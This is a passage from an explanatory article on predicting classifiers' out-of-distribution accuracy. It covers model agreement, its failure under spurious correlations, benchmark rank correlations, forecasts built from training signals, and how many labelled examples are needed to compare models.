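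The agreement check doesn't require many separate training runs. With checkpoints from a single run, the estimates were off by 2.2 points on a CIFAR-10 replica and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. Fine-tuned models need more care, because runs that start from the same pretrained network may be too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of varying such runs: changing the random start for the last layer, the order of the data, or the subset used for training. Only the first reliably produced the agreement line.

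### When models agree on the wrong answer

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models classify 100 bird pictures, and the background misleads both on the same 36. Each also misclassifies two pictures that the other gets right. Both models are 62% accurate, but they agree on 96 of the 100 pictures. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 53.

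Liang and colleagues found that agreement between models followed a moon-shaped curve on data sets with spurious correlations. Accuracy followed a similar but lower curve, so estimates of out-of-distribution accuracy based on agreement would be too high. Agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly on their data sets without spurious correlations. They suggest that models' errors are no longer independent when spurious correlations are present, because different models learn the same spurious features to varying degrees.

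The method could fail badly on the coloured digits. Networks that all classify by colour would agree on nearly every picture, both before and after the reversal. The method would therefore predict almost no loss in accuracy, but accuracy would fall to about 10%. A clear agreement line is thus weaker evidence than a missing one, because it doesn't rule out a shortcut that all the models share.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten ways of predicting OOD performance without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 OOD data sets. For each method, they measured how well its predictions ranked the models. The rank correlations for the agreement method include:

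| OOD data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.859 |
| Online comments | 0.818 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.473 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.162 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | −0.530 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | −0.637 |

On the last two, the models predicted to do best tended to do worst. Switching to another method is not a safe remedy, because one based on how far apart a network's features lie for different predicted classes had correlations of 0.75 on the tissue slides and 0.78 on CheXpert, but −0.85 on the comments.

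Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on the worst groups largely to spurious correlations. They checked this by splitting PACS by class, which creates groups without a strong spurious correlation. The agreement method's rank correlations on these groups stayed between 0.68 and 0.92. This supports their explanation, but the comparison also changes the data set. The CelebA group has only 180 test images, so chance may explain part of its low correlation.

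### Forecasts from training signals

Agreement requires unlabelled data from the new site. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tested whether training signals alone can predict that OOD accuracy is about to fall behind in-distribution accuracy. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A coloured pixel in the corner revealed the label in every training picture but was absent from the OOD pictures.

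Monin recorded nine quantities at each training step:

- the loss and accuracy on the current batch of pictures
- the overall size of the weights and of the gradient
- how far the weights had moved since the previous step and since the start
- the network's average confidence, its average confidence when correct, and the entropy of its predictions, which is higher when the network is less certain

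A logistic regression predicted whether a lasting gap of more than 5 points between ID and OOD accuracy would open within the next 200 steps. Its inputs were each quantity's current value and the mean, standard deviation and slope of that quantity over the last 100 steps.

Half the test cases came shortly before such a gap, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The forecasts were right 74% of the time on held-out runs and 71–72% on two further sets of runs. Forecasts based only on the number of training steps did no better than guessing, and those based on current values without the recent history were right only 61–63% of the time. In runs where no gap opened, the full forecast raised false alarms at about 3% of steps, or some 350 steps in a run of 12,000, so a single alarm would be weak evidence of a coming gap.

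Monin then applied the forecaster, without retraining, to a different kind of network. Accuracy fell to 58% with all nine signals but was 65% with only confidence and entropy. Signals based on weights and gradients did worse than guessing, at 38%, presumably because their scale depends on the architecture.

These results come from very small networks and a shortcut that is always right in training. Monin also needed OOD accuracy to train the forecaster to recognize when gaps had opened, and excluded runs where a gap opened very early. A team facing an unfamiliar shift would not have such examples, so the forecasts cannot yet replace data from the new site.

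### What 200 labels can settle

A small labelled sample avoids most of these assumptions. If a model is 80% accurate at the clinic, its score on 200 randomly chosen X-rays has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. That is precise enough to detect a drop from 95%, and it would easily have distinguished the IRM models that scored 10% and 65% on the reversed digits.

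It is not enough to rank similar models. When two models answer the same n examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is

√((d − Δ²) / n)

Here d is the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, and Δ is the true difference. The table assumes accuracies of 80% and 82%, with d at 10%:

| Labelled examples | Standard error, one model | Standard error, difference |
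|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

With 200 labels, the 2-point difference is smaller than its standard error, and it takes about 1,000 labels for the difference to be twice its standard error. When many models are compared, the top score also tends to overestimate that model's accuracy. If twenty models were all 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best would score about 85% on 200 examples by luck. Real models share many errors, which makes the overestimate smaller.

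The clinic can compare two models with fewer labels by labelling only the X-rays on which they disagree, since the others cannot affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 10% of cases, the clinic needs only 200 labels to compare them on 2,000 X-rays. The standard error of the difference then falls to 0.7 points, but the clinic cannot tell from these labels how accurate either model is overall.

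The sample should cover many patients, because several images of one patient are not independent evidence. Even then, a random sample may miss a failure in a small group. In the proportions of the Waterbirds training data, 200 random pictures would include only two or three waterbirds on land. A team that knows the four groups could instead label 50 pictures from each. The standard error for a group with 60% accuracy would be about 7 points, small enough to show that the model does far worse there than its 97% average.
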